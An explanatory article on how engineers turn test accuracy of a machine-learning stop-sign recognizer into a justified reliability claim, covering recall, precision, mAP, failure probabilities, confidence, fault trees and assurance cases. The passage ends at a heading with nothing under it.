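# Justifying the Reliability of a Machine-Learning Object Recognizer: From Test Results to a Judgment

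## Recognizers, accuracy scores and reliability claims

An object recognizer is a program that takes in data from a sensor, usually a camera, and outputs which objects are present and where they are. Self-driving vehicles, security cameras and military systems use them. Almost all current recognizers are machine-learning models, in which a neural network learns what a bicycle looks like from many thousands of labeled images instead of following rules written by an engineer. Developers measure these models' accuracy on collections of test images and publish the results. But anyone who puts a recognizer into a vehicle needs to know how often it will fail on the road and how certain that estimate is.

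Estimating a failure rate in use from test accuracy is a task for safety assurance, the part of engineering concerned with justifying trust in a system before people depend on it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues set this task out as a structured argument in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report they wrote at Adelard, a London safety assurance firm, for the UK defence laboratory Dstl.

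In a hypothetical example, a vehicle has a camera and a recognizer for stop signs. The maker must show with 95% confidence that the recognizer misses at most 1 sign in 1,000 approaches. Engineers call each approach a "demand", meaning an occasion on which a system has to work.

### How developers train and test a recognizer

For each image, a recognizer outputs a set of rectangular boxes. Each box comes with a class label (such as "stop sign" or "bicycle") and a number, as Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO26 recognizers, explains in its documentation. The number is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher number is meant to indicate that the output is more likely to be correct. Developers often call this number "confidence", but "score" is a safer name, for reasons explained below. Whoever installs the recognizer picks a threshold, and the system ignores every box with a score below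 it.

Training starts from images on which people have marked the objects by hand. These labels, called the ground truth, count as the correct answers. The network contains a very large number of adjustable weights. A training program gives the network an image, computes a "loss" that grows with the distance between the network's output and the label, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

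A network can perform much better on its training images than on new ones, so developers keep some images back for testing. The standard public collection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), which covers 80 categories of everyday objects, including stop signs. Ultralytics lists 118,287 COCO images for training, 5,000 for checking progress during development, and 20,288 for benchmarking the finished model. On COCO's main accuracy measure, one recognizer in *A Unified Interactive Model Evaluation for Classification, Object Detection, and Instance Segmentation* (2023) scored 65.2% on its training images and 50.8% on test images.

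### False positives, false negatives, recall and precision

The simplest way to score the stop-sign recognizer is to have it classify each image as containing a stop sign or not, then compare its output with the ground truth. Suppose its maker tests it on 20,000 road images, of which 200 contain a stop sign.

| | Recognizer reports a sign | Recognizer reports no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in the image | 184 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) |
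| No sign in the image | 4 (false positives) | 19,796 (true negatives) |

Accuracy, the share of all images that the recognizer got right, is (184 + 19,796) / 20,000, or 99.9%. Recall, the share of real signs that it found, is 184 / (184 + 16), or 92%. Precision, the share of its reports that were real signs, is 184 / (184 + 4), or about 98%.

The recognizer is therefore 99.9% accurate even though it misses one sign in twelve or thirteen. Signs appear in only 1% of the images, so the 19,796 easy images without a sign far outnumber the 16 misses and keep the accuracy high. Bloomfield and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that always outputs "no", which is 99% accurate when the target occurs in 1% of cases.

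Recall and precision both depend on the threshold. If the maker lowers it, the recognizer might find 10 of the 16 missed signs but also report 90 more signs that are not there. Recall would rise to 97% and precision would fall to about 67%. The better threshold depends on what the vehicle does with the output. Missing a stop sign can put the vehicle into crossing traffic, which is usually worse than braking for a sign that is not there, although unnecessary braking can endanger a driver close behind.

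### Overlap and mean average precision

A predicted box can be roughly right, so evaluators need a rule for when it counts as correct. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area that the two cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by 18% of its width and down by 18% of its height has an IoU of about 0.5. So does a box that covers the whole object but is 41% too wide and 41% too tall. Either box would probably do for a vehicle that only has to detect that a stop sign is ahead, but the oversized box could be the worse mistake for a vehicle that estimates distance from the size of the box.

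Average precision (AP) summarizes performance at all thresholds in one number. The evaluator moves the threshold from strict to lax and records, for each level of recall r, the best precision p(r) the recognizer can reach with at least that recall. AP is the area under the resulting curve, ∫₀¹ p(r) dr, and equals 1 for a perfect recognizer. On COCO, the evaluator computes AP for every category at ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages all the results to get mean average precision (mAP). According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), COCO's yearly challenges and public leaderboards made mAP the field's common measure.

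The mAP score is useful for comparing models but poorly suited to judging a single installed recognizer. The vehicle will run at one threshold, so the relevant measures are recall and precision at that threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point about AP in general. mAP also averages over 80 categories, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal on stop signs.

The best COCO result they could quote in February 2021 was an mAP of 0.588. The best average recall at the time was 0.69, even with 100 boxes allowed per image, and they judged this to be probably at least an order of magnitude short of what a vehicle would need if it relied on such a recognizer alone. By March 2026 the record mAP had risen only to 0.66, shared by the top three entries on CodaLab's *COCO Detection Challenge (Bounding Box)*, the official evaluation server. Scylla, the company in first place, reports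 an mAP of 0.662 and an average recall of 0.81. Its copy of the leaderboard shows that two rivals made their last entries, also at 0.66, in 2023, so the record had hardly moved in more than two years. A recognizer in *DINOv3* (2025) reached 0.661, but on COCO's validation images, so the comparison is inexact.

The recognizers with record accuracy may be too slow for a vehicle, which needs results many times a second. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Kalfaoglu, 2026) describes fast models that take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a common graphics processor and reach an mAP of 0.409 to 0.575. The highest of these scores is still slightly below the overall record of 2021.

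An average recall of 0.81 includes results under very strict overlap requirements, where a slightly misplaced box counts as a miss, so it does not quite mean that the recognizer overlooks 19% of objects. In Scylla's figures, average recall is 0.93 for large objects but 0.69 for small ones, and a stop sign is a small object at the distance where a fast vehicle has to start braking.

### From accuracy to a reliability claim

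Reliability engineers use the failure probability, the chance that a system fails on a demand drawn at random from real use. A reliability claim is a statement that this probability is below a given bound, in stated conditions and with stated confidence. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a standard wording from assurance guidance, in which the "probability of failure on demand" is "less than X". For the stop-sign recognizer, X is 1 in 1,000.

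An accuracy of 99.9% on the test set means 1 error in 1,000, but it is not equivalent to the reliability claim. One reason, shown in the table, is that the recognizer with that accuracy missed 80 signs per 1,000. Even if the maker improved it until it found all 200 signs in the test set, that result would not establish the claim.

For one thing, 200 signs are too few to show that the recognizer misses no more than 1 sign in 1,000, the most the vehicle can tolerate. A recognizer that misses 1 in 100 would still have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finding all 200, if each sign is an independent draw. A perfect result on a small test is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, and a percentage alone doesn't show how large the test was. Statistical methods can be used to calculate what bound on the failure rate a given number of trials and failures supports.

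The test also counted individual images, but the claim is about whole approaches to a sign, during which the camera takes dozens of images of it. A recognizer can miss the sign in some of these images and still find it in good time. If it finds the sign only in the last few, it has failed, whatever its recall per image. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a vehicle need not detect a stop sign in every frame but must do so within a suitably short time.

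A failure probability holds only for a particular operating domain (the places and conditions in which people mean to use the recognizer) and operational profile (how often each kind of demand occurs there). A test set may have a quite different mix of places, weather and light. The Adelard authors cite an experiment with a YOLO traffic-light recognizer trained on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.55 on a Brazilian one and 0.51 on an American one. Any one of these scores, quoted without its country, would have misled buyers in some other country. For the same reason, they doubt that results on a general collection such as COCO could support claims about the quality of a sensor's output in a particular application. Such results can still show that the underlying software is of good quality and fast enough.

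### Three things called confidence

The 95% confidence in the stop-sign requirement is almost unrelated to the number 0.95 that a recognizer may well attach to a box.

The model's score applies to a single output, and its meaning can be unclear. In the original YOLO design, the score is meant to equal the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the IoU of the box with the true one. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean a 50% chance that a perfectly placed box contains an object, or certainty that a box with an IoU of 0.5 contains one. Scores from different methods are also not on a common scale. Bloomfield and colleagues describe tests of two ways of scoring image classifiers' outputs. Both separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but a sensible threshold was around 0.7 for one and 0.9 for the other. An engineer can use scores to filter outputs after testing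 where to put the threshold, but needs separate evidence to treat the scores as probabilities of being right.

A statistical confidence level describes a rule for turning trial results into an upper bound on the failure probability. If the maker repeated the whole trial many times, a 95% rule would give a bound at or above the true failure probability in at least 95% of the repetitions. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular recognizer meets its target.

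That probability has to be a degree of belief. An assessor might look at the design, the training data and the trials, and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. To calculate such a confidence level, she needs a prior, meaning what she believed before she saw the trial results, and the prior can matter a lot. The Adelard paper shows how many miles of failure-free driving would support a bound on a whole vehicle's failure rate with 95% confidence. The mileage depends on whether the assessor began 10% or 90% sure that the rate was below 1 failure in 10,000 miles.

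The last two meanings of "confidence" both concern how strongly evidence supports a bound, and the word is reasonable for either if the writer makes clear which one applies. A model's score does not measure that support, even when it is close to 1.

### The assurance case

A degree of belief needs good reasons behind it, and safety engineers set those reasons out in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property. Engineers in the nuclear, defence and medical industries already use assurance cases. The notation in the Adelard report has three basic parts. Claims are statements about the system, such as "the recognizer misses at most 1 stop sign in 1,000 approaches". Evidence consists of facts, such as the log of a road trial. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the two. A broad claim rarely follows directly from any one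 piece of evidence, so the engineer breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to check.

Every such step needs its own defence, called a side claim in the notation. If the maker argues from a road trial to a failure probability in use, the side claim might be that the approaches in the trial were a fair sample of those in use. A defeater is a reason for doubt. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's vehicle missing five signs in a week. Others weaken the support for the claim without showing that it is false, such as a reviewer's discovery that the testers drove only in daylight. The engineer deliberately looks for defeaters, and either answers each one or accepts less confidence in the claim.

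This structure suits a recognizer because no single kind of evidence is likely to be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2019 that trials and driving experience were unlikely to justify an autonomous vehicle by themselves. Their 2021 report for Dstl offers templates, which are partly filled-in arguments that an engineer adapts to a particular system. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a machine-learning sensor and later changes to the system. The team tried out parts of them at two workshops, where specialists from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters.

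The sensor template divides the argument between evidence from development and evidence from trials. Bloomfield and colleagues are least sure about how to combine the two into one reliability figure. They call justifying the sensor's performance, "particularly its reliability", a "difficult issue". Their list of defeaters includes the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability and the difficulty of comparing and combining machine-learning accuracy measures. They give a practical remedy for most defeaters on the list, such as an audit or a longer trial, but only "further research" for the accuracy measures.

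## Stating the claim: what counts as a failure, and how often it may happen

The requirement that the recognizer miss at most 1 stop sign in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence, is still too vague to test. Two engineers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether a sign reported late was a miss, or whether a drive in snow should count. The maker has to define the demand, the failure and the operating domain, and set the bound and the confidence level. It should do this before the trial so that it can't choose definitions to suit the results.

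### The demand

Everyone uses the demand as the unit of counting. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each classifier decision as one demand, even if the classifier uses many camera and radar readings to make it. The stop-sign claim counts whole approaches because the vehicle decides once per approach whether to stop.

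A failure rate that seems negligible per frame can seem high per hour. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) estimated how often an experimental lidar (laser distance-measuring) detector might cause a crash into a stopped car. Under pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped car at every intersection, their upper bound was 2.2 crashes in 10 million frames, or one crash every 126 hours at ten frames a second.

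The maker also has to decide which approaches count. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light test in which the evaluators recorded an error when a passing lorry hid a red light, although no camera could have seen the light. If the maker leaves out approaches with a hidden sign, another part of the safety argument must cover them.

### When a late report becomes a failure

The stop-sign recognizer fails if it does not report a sign in time for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose t is 0.5 seconds, a is a fairly gentle 3 m/s², and the camera can resolve a sign from 80 meters and takes ten frames a second.

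| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time left to find the sign | Frames in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 7.7 s | about 77 |
| 50 km/h | 39 m | 2.9 s | about 29 |
| 70 km/h | 73 m | 0.4 s | about 4 |

The same recognizer therefore has a much harder task at 70 km/h than at 50 km/h. Braking more sharply would give it more time but would create some risk for a driver close behind.

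The claim must also define "reported", because vehicle software rarely acts on a single frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of requiring the recognizer to classify an object correctly in at least 4 of 5 frames. In Salay and colleagues' system, a tracker (software that follows an object from frame to frame) kept a car on its list until the detector had missed it in nine frames in a row. Five more frames without braking could then make a crash unavoidable, so a dangerous failure took at least 14 missed frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses these figures for a two-dimensional object detector and treats a miss as hazardous only inside a region of interest.

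Reporting an object in the wrong position can be as bad as missing it. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) groups misses with any other error that makes a situation look safer than it is, such as reporting an object as farther away than it is.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows why detection alone is a poor criterion. On March 18, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The system classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the Uber's path. According to *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the investigation, the software reset its tracking at each new classification, so it did not recognize that she was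 moving into the lane. The system identified a bicycle entering its path only 1.2 seconds before impact and could not brake in time, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

The changing labels were one of several causes of the crash. The investigators also found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the police determined that the operator, whose job was to intervene, had been watching a television show. But a test that counted any detection by the sensors as a success would have recorded one more than five seconds before the crash. The maker of the stop-sign recognizer should therefore judge the output that the vehicle acts on. One suitable rule would require the recognizer to report a stop sign, at roughly the right distance, in at least 4 of 5 consecutive frames before the last stopping point.

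### Recall per image and failures per approach

The recall per image is not enough to calculate the failure probability per approach, because frames may not fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a YOLO traffic-light recognizer with a recall of up to 0.889 on single images. If frames did fail independently, it would miss the same light in all of ten frames with a probability of (1 − 0.889)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. A stop-sign recognizer with the same recall would then fail less than one three-millionth as often as its requirement allows.

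However, frames from one approach are not independent. A faded sign is faded in every frame, and a branch that covers a sign in one frame will probably cover it in the next. Suppose 998 signs in 1,000 are ordinary, and the recognizer finds them in 88.9% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The other two signs are so faded that it never finds them. Its recall per image is still 88.7%, but it fails on at least 2 approaches in 1,000, twice the permitted rate.

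Tracking results suggest that real misses do cluster like this. MOT16 is a public collection of videos in which people have labeled 759 tracks, each the path of one object (generally a pedestrian) through a video. The objects appear 182,326 times in individual frames. The most accurate of the four tracking programs in the Adelard report missed 24% of these appearances and "mostly lost" 21.9% of the tracks, meaning that it followed the object for less than 20% of its time in view. If it had missed 24% of appearances at random, it would have mostly lost about one in 40,000 ten-frame tracks, and longer tracks even less often. The average track in MOT16 has 240 frames. The other three programs show the same pattern, missing 25% to 48% of appearances and mostly losing 19% to 40% of tracks.

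This evidence is indirect, since it comes from pedestrians and whole tracking programs, and it cannot provide a figure for stop signs. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude only that repeated misses of the same objects are possible, which casts doubt on any claimed benefit from having several images. Salay and colleagues had the same problem. They took 6.7% as the upper bound on misses per frame in ordinary scenes and calculated that the detector would miss 14 or more of 55 frames in about 1 approach in 90,000. The calculation assumes independent frames, but they concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

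*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends that engineers assume errors in estimated distance are positively dependent between neighboring frames unless they have strong arguments against it. The length of a gap in detection can also matter more than the overall share of missed frames. In simulations of one vehicle following another in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), increasing the share of frames with a detection beyond about 75% did not prevent any more collisions, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

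The maker should therefore score whole approaches directly. Separate approaches can also be related, for instance when a test vehicle passes the same sign every day, but that is a matter for the statistics of trials.

### A separate claim for false alarms

False positives, or false alarms, need a separate claim because they happen mostly where there is no sign to approach. Their rate is naturally measured by distance or driving time, for example at most one unnecessary stop in 10,000 kilometers. Both claims must hold for the same software at the same score threshold. Otherwise, the maker could meet each claim with a configuration that fails the other.

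The danger of a false alarm depends on the traffic behind the vehicle. Oboril and colleagues calculated that on German highways, a false alarm would have to cause emergency braking for more than a second to have noticeable consequences. Even then, a severe collision at 130 km/h would occur only if another car were following less than 20 meters behind. They therefore focused on misses, a choice that might not suit dense city traffic.

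A combined error count can also favor the wrong recognizer. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compared systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. For cars, BEVFusion produced far fewer serious false alarms than AB3DMOT (454 against 4,816) but more serious misses (919 against 696). Adding the two kinds of error together would favor BEVFusion and hide its larger number of serious misses, which are the errors that lead to collisions.

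Records of past operation often don't distinguish the two types of failure. Salako and Muhammad studied what an assessor can conclude from such records and found that even attempts to use them cautiously could produce dangerously optimistic results.

### Measures that weight errors by danger

Kaul and colleagues' work is part of a recent effort to replace average precision with measures that account for danger. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) combine an object's speed, orientation, distance and size with the damage a collision could do into a single score. *EPSM* (2025) describes a joint score for object and lane detection. In a collection of accident scenarios, this score revealed dangerous errors that precision and recall did not.

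Kaul and colleagues rate a miss by the hardest braking the vehicle would need while the miss lasts, and a false alarm by the total speed the vehicle would lose. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a serious error. In one of the most serious errors, BEVFusion missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 frames, and the required braking reached 10 m/s², which is the measure's cap and roughly the hardest a car can brake.

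These measures depend on judging which objects are dangerous, and that judgment is still unreliable. About 90% of the missed cars that Kaul and colleagues' method rated as serious on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, because the method ignores lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding failures that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it for safety certification.

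Critical pedestrians are especially difficult to identify. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested existing danger measures on simulated accidents. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best existing measure scored 0.39 on pedestrians. Their own measure scored 0.57 but overlooked 55% of the critical pedestrians. A trained classifier did much better, scoring about 0.94 across all road users. However, the classifier was learning to reproduce labels that they had computed from rules, since the field has no standard definition of a critical object.

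For stop signs, the maker can avoid most of this difficulty because every sign that applies to the vehicle requires a stop, and the last stopping point separates harmless misses from dangerous ones. Weighted measures could still help the maker choose between recognizers during development, but they do not give a failure probability.

### The operating domain

Uber's test program shows what a written operating domain can contain. According to the NTSB, the company limited its vehicles in the Tempe area to 45 mph (72 km/h) and to urban and rural roads other than highways. It excluded heavy rain, heavy snow and accumulated snow on the road, but allowed wet roads and any lighting. The software would start only on a route the company had mapped, while the operators were responsible for observing the weather limits. A maker that leaves snow out of its reliability claim needs a similar way to keep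 the vehicle out of snow.

The domain also has to cover what other people do there. The woman in Tempe crossed a designated test route away from a crosswalk, so she was inside Uber's operating domain even though Uber had not considered such pedestrians in its design. For a stop-sign recognizer, the domain might similarly include signs with stickers or graffiti and signs that a truck has knocked askew.

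Within the domain, the failure probability depends on the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, express this as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where x is a possible input, I(x) is 1 if the recognizer gets that input wrong and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the probability density of that input in use. They define it for single inputs to a classifier, but it works equally well if x is a whole approach.

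Suppose the recognizer fails on 1 approach in 2,000 by day and 1 in 200 by night. If one customer makes 10% of its approaches at night, the overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00095, just below the bound of 0.001. If another customer makes 20% of its approaches at night, the same recognizer has a failure probability of 0.0014, and the claim is false. Even the first customer may be unhappy with a night failure rate five times the bound, so the maker might add a separate claim for night driving.

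### From a safety target to a bound

The bound of 1 in 1,000 should follow from the requirements for the whole vehicle. Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study, in which a team takes each flow of data through the system and asks what would happen if it arrived too late, had the wrong value or had no value. The team then links causes to consequences and arranges them in a fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and the component failures that could cause it below. An AND gate means that an event requires all the events below it, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

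For the stop sign, suppose the maker will accept at most 1 collision in 1 million approaches. A collision requires that the vehicle fails to stop AND that crossing traffic is in the way and cannot avoid it, which happens on, say, 1 approach in 50. The vehicle may therefore fail to stop on at most 5 approaches in 100,000. It can fail to stop because it does not know about the sign OR because of a fault elsewhere, such as in the brakes. The maker allows 1 in 100,000 for other faults, which leaves 4 in 100,000 for unknown signs. The vehicle also carries a map of stop signs, which lacks 4% of them. A sign stays unknown only if it is missing from the map AND the recognizer misses it, so the permitted failure probability p satisfies

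0.04 × p = 0.00004, which gives p = 0.001.

The result depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the map lacked 8% of signs, the recognizer would have to achieve a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. The multiplication is also valid only if the recognizer does as well on unmapped signs as on others, but a temporary sign at roadworks may be both unmapped and hard to see. Dong and colleagues expect engineers to repeat this process several times, trying different allocations and improving components until all the targets are achievable.

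The tree does not supply the target at the top. A vehicle that meets five stop signs a day would have one such collision in about 550 years, but a fleet of 10,000 such vehicles would have about 18 a year. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what it is compared with.

The most common comparison is with human drivers. Oboril and colleagues used official figures for German highways, where people drove 252.8 billion kilometers in 2019 and caused 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one severe accident in about 130,000 hours, which can be rounded to 100,000. In their data, vehicles spent about 20% of the time in situations where a miss could cause a collision, so matching the rounded human rate would allow one severe miss in 20,000 hours. They suggest that an automated vehicle should do 10 to 100 times better than a human driver.

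They then tried the calculation on a lidar detector from academic research, which had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, in 1.4 hours of recordings. Counting each of those frames as a separate error, they calculated a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once would have given about 2.3 hours, so the choice of unit alone changes the answer more than fivefold. Both figures are far below human performance, even allowing for their worst-case assumption that the car ahead is always standing still.

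Human performance is an imperfect benchmark. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, and statistics for one kind of road are of little use for another. Often nobody has collected the figures. Dong and colleagues wanted to use human divers as the benchmark for an underwater inspection robot but reported a lack of data on how often divers fail. The maker of a stop-sign recognizer would probably have similar trouble finding out how many signs human drivers miss.

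Dong and colleagues list several other principles that regulators have used. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the United States has a similar rule for medical devices. The British principle is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Under this principle, a recognizer that meets its bound might still be unacceptable if a cheap second camera would halve the failures.

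Standards give target values for some systems. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels for functions that act on demand. The least strict covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and the strictest from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000. The stop-sign bound is on the border between the middle two. Salako and Muhammad explain that under ISO 26262, the main standard for cars, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it, and the rating determines how rigorous development and testing must be. The standard does not give a permitted miss rate for a neural network. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the approach to AI and offers guidance on building the safety argument. A maker will therefore usually have to derive and defend its own figure.

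### The confidence

The maker can now write out the claim. With 95% confidence, the probability that the recognizer fails to report a stop sign by the last stopping point is at most 1 in 1,000 per approach. The claim covers approaches on mapped urban roads at up to 50 km/h, outside snow and heavy rain, with 10% of approaches at night. The maker should also state whether the 95% is a statistical confidence level or an assessor's degree of belief.

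The maker's confidence in a claim about the vehicle may be lower than its 95% confidence in the recognizer. If the maker has 95% confidence in each of the recognizer's bound, the map's bound and the estimate of crossing traffic, its confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%. Salay and colleagues used 99% confidence for the quantities they measured, and acknowledge that their argument still needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

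Their results also show how a shortage of data can affect a bound. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Because the crowded sample was so small, its upper bound was 11.0%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary scenes. When they used these bounds to estimate the probability of failure over whole approaches, crowded scenes contributed 89% of it, although only 3.5% of the data came from such scenes and the detector had done slightly better in them. More recordings of crowded streets might have improved the estimate considerably without any change to the detector.

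## Dividing the claim into sub-claims

The maker's evidence for the stop-sign claim consists of bench tests of the camera, records of how its engineers trained the model, scores on collections of images, simulated drives and a road trial. The maker has to divide the claim into sub-claims that this evidence can support, and then justify how it puts them back together.

### Hardware and model

The sensor template that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl first separates the model's output from everything else about the device. A camera can overheat, lose power or let in water, and the vehicle must cope when it does. Engineers have long tested for such faults on the bench, so the template puts these matters in a separate branch. The other branch contains the harder claim that the component meets its requirements for recognizing objects.

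Even this simple division needs a side claim that the two branches together cover every way the device could miss a sign. Suppose bench tests show that the camera works in the rain, and the model finds enough signs in images from a dry lens. Neither result shows that the model can find a sign through water droplets. The maker has to support the side claim, perhaps by testing the model on images from a wet camera.

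Splitting a claim is one of five kinds of step, or "blocks", in the notation. An engineer can also define a vague claim more precisely, as the maker did when it defined a late report. She can substitute one object for another, for example by arguing that the model on the vehicle's computer behaves like the one on the development computer. She can calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence directly to a claim. Having so few kinds of step helps reviewers, because each kind needs a typical side claim. A substitution, for example, needs the claim that the two objects are equivalent in the respects that matter.

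### Development evidence and trials

The template supports the recognition claim with two branches. The development branch covers the choice of algorithm, the data, the training process and the software tools. The trials branch covers the recognizer's behavior in real and simulated tests.

In the cheapest trials, a copy of the model processes computer-generated scenes. The engineer can stage a near collision without risk, repeat it exactly and trace where a fault began. Running the model on the vehicle's own computer makes the test more realistic, although the scenes are still artificial. A test track provides real images, and public roads add unplanned traffic and weather, but the engineer has less control and failures are harder to reproduce. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using different kinds of trial at different stages of development and basing the amount of testing on the risk.

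The argument joins the two branches with a side claim that together they justify the stated confidence. Development evidence might supply the assessor's prior, which the trial results confirm or change. Bloomfield and colleagues call this side claim extremely important and technically challenging. They suggest supporting it with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favorable prior that fits the beliefs the assessor can justify.

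### A separate subcase and four environments

Bloomfield and colleagues move data quality, staff competence, the engineering process and trust in tools into a separate subcase, because arguments about them can distract from how often the recognizer fails. If that subcase holds, the assessor can concentrate on performance.

The performance evidence comes from four environments. For the stop-sign recognizer, the real environment is the road, and the simulated environment is a virtual copy of it. The development environment is the maker's own test images, and the generic environment is public image collections such as COCO. Each claim specifies a property, the environment where it was measured and the evidence. "The recognizer finds the sign in 97% of our test images" is a claim about the development environment, so the maker needs a further argument to apply it to the road.

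The table shows a possible tree for the stop-sign recognizer, with invented evidence and one defeater for each claim.

| Part of the tree | Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The camera works in the expected heat, cold and damp | Bench test report | The test did not include condensation on the lens |
| Subcase: data | The labels are correct | A second labeler checked 2,000 images | Both labelers followed the same faulty instructions |
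| Subcase: staff and process | Competent engineers followed a sound training process | Audit of the training log | The team chose the final model by its score on the test images |
| Subcase: tools | The model gives the same output on the vehicle's computer | Comparison on 10,000 images | A software update followed the comparison |
| Performance: generic | The underlying software is accurate and fast enough | COCO results | The tests used a faster computer than the vehicle's |
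| Performance: development | The recognizer finds signs in the maker's test images | Recall on 5,000 images | The images come from the same streets as the training images |
| Performance: simulated | It reports signs in time in difficult light | 50,000 simulated approaches | Simulated glare differs from real glare |
| Performance: real | It reports signs in time on the road | Log of the road trial | The trial included few approaches at night |
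| Joining side claim | The evidence together justifies 95% confidence in the bound | A statistician's review of the calculation | The calculation counts the same evidence twice |

### What existing evidence can support

Bloomfield and colleagues also list evidence that engineers already have and the claims it might support. They describe the claims as rather speculative. The following table gives some of their examples, with an assumption that each claim requires.

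| Evidence | Possible claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 handles 20 COCO images a second with an mAP of at least 0.5 | It can process 20 images a second in the vehicle | The vehicle's computer is as fast as the one in the test |
| YOLOv3 has a recall of 0.87 on traffic-light images | It finds the lights in 87% of images that contain them | The lights in the test are typical of those in use |
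| A system found every red light in a test within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 meters away | It finds all red lights before the vehicle's last stopping point | The test included enough difficult lights |
| A tracker followed 41% of pedestrians and lost 19% | It finds 80% of pedestrians who are visible for a second or more | Every pedestrian it did not lose counts as found |
| Human drivers took over 110 times in 1.4 million miles | The vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence | Crashes are no more frequent than takeovers |

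Some of these assumptions are doubtful. If "lost" has its usual meaning in tracking tests, a program that follows a pedestrian for little more than 20% of her time in view has not lost her, but it may start following her too late for a vehicle to stop. The crash claim is safer but very weak, since conventional vehicles in the United States have about 2 crashes per million miles.

None of the claims gives a failure probability per demand that a maker could compare with a bound of 1 in 1,000. The claim about red lights comes closest, because it concerns whole approaches and the stopping distance. The maker of a stop-sign recognizer could collect the same kind of evidence if it recorded the number of approaches and drew them fairly from the operating domain.

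### Using defeaters to improve the tree

The maker can use the defeaters in a new assurance case to decide what to do next. Suppose one defeater is that the road trial included few approaches at night. The maker can drive more at night until these approaches reach the 10% stated in its claim, then add the sub-claim "at least 10% of trial approaches took place at night", with the driving log as evidence. Or it can limit the reliability claim to daylight. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep a defeater on record even after it no longer applies, so that reviewers can follow how the case changed.

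Engineers can look for defeaters by studying past failures, holding workshops with outside specialists, or writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. A counter-case is useful because it gives someone the job of attacking the claim. The people who built the tree may overlook its faults, and Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt.

In principle, each unanswered defeater should reduce confidence in the claim by a definite amount. The template has a place for this calculation but describes the method as a research topic. Engineers will often just judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough to ignore. This is unsatisfactory for a claim with 95% confidence, because if the statistics alone give exactly 95%, any remaining doubt about the trial brings the total below that figure.

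### AMLAS and the SMIRK case

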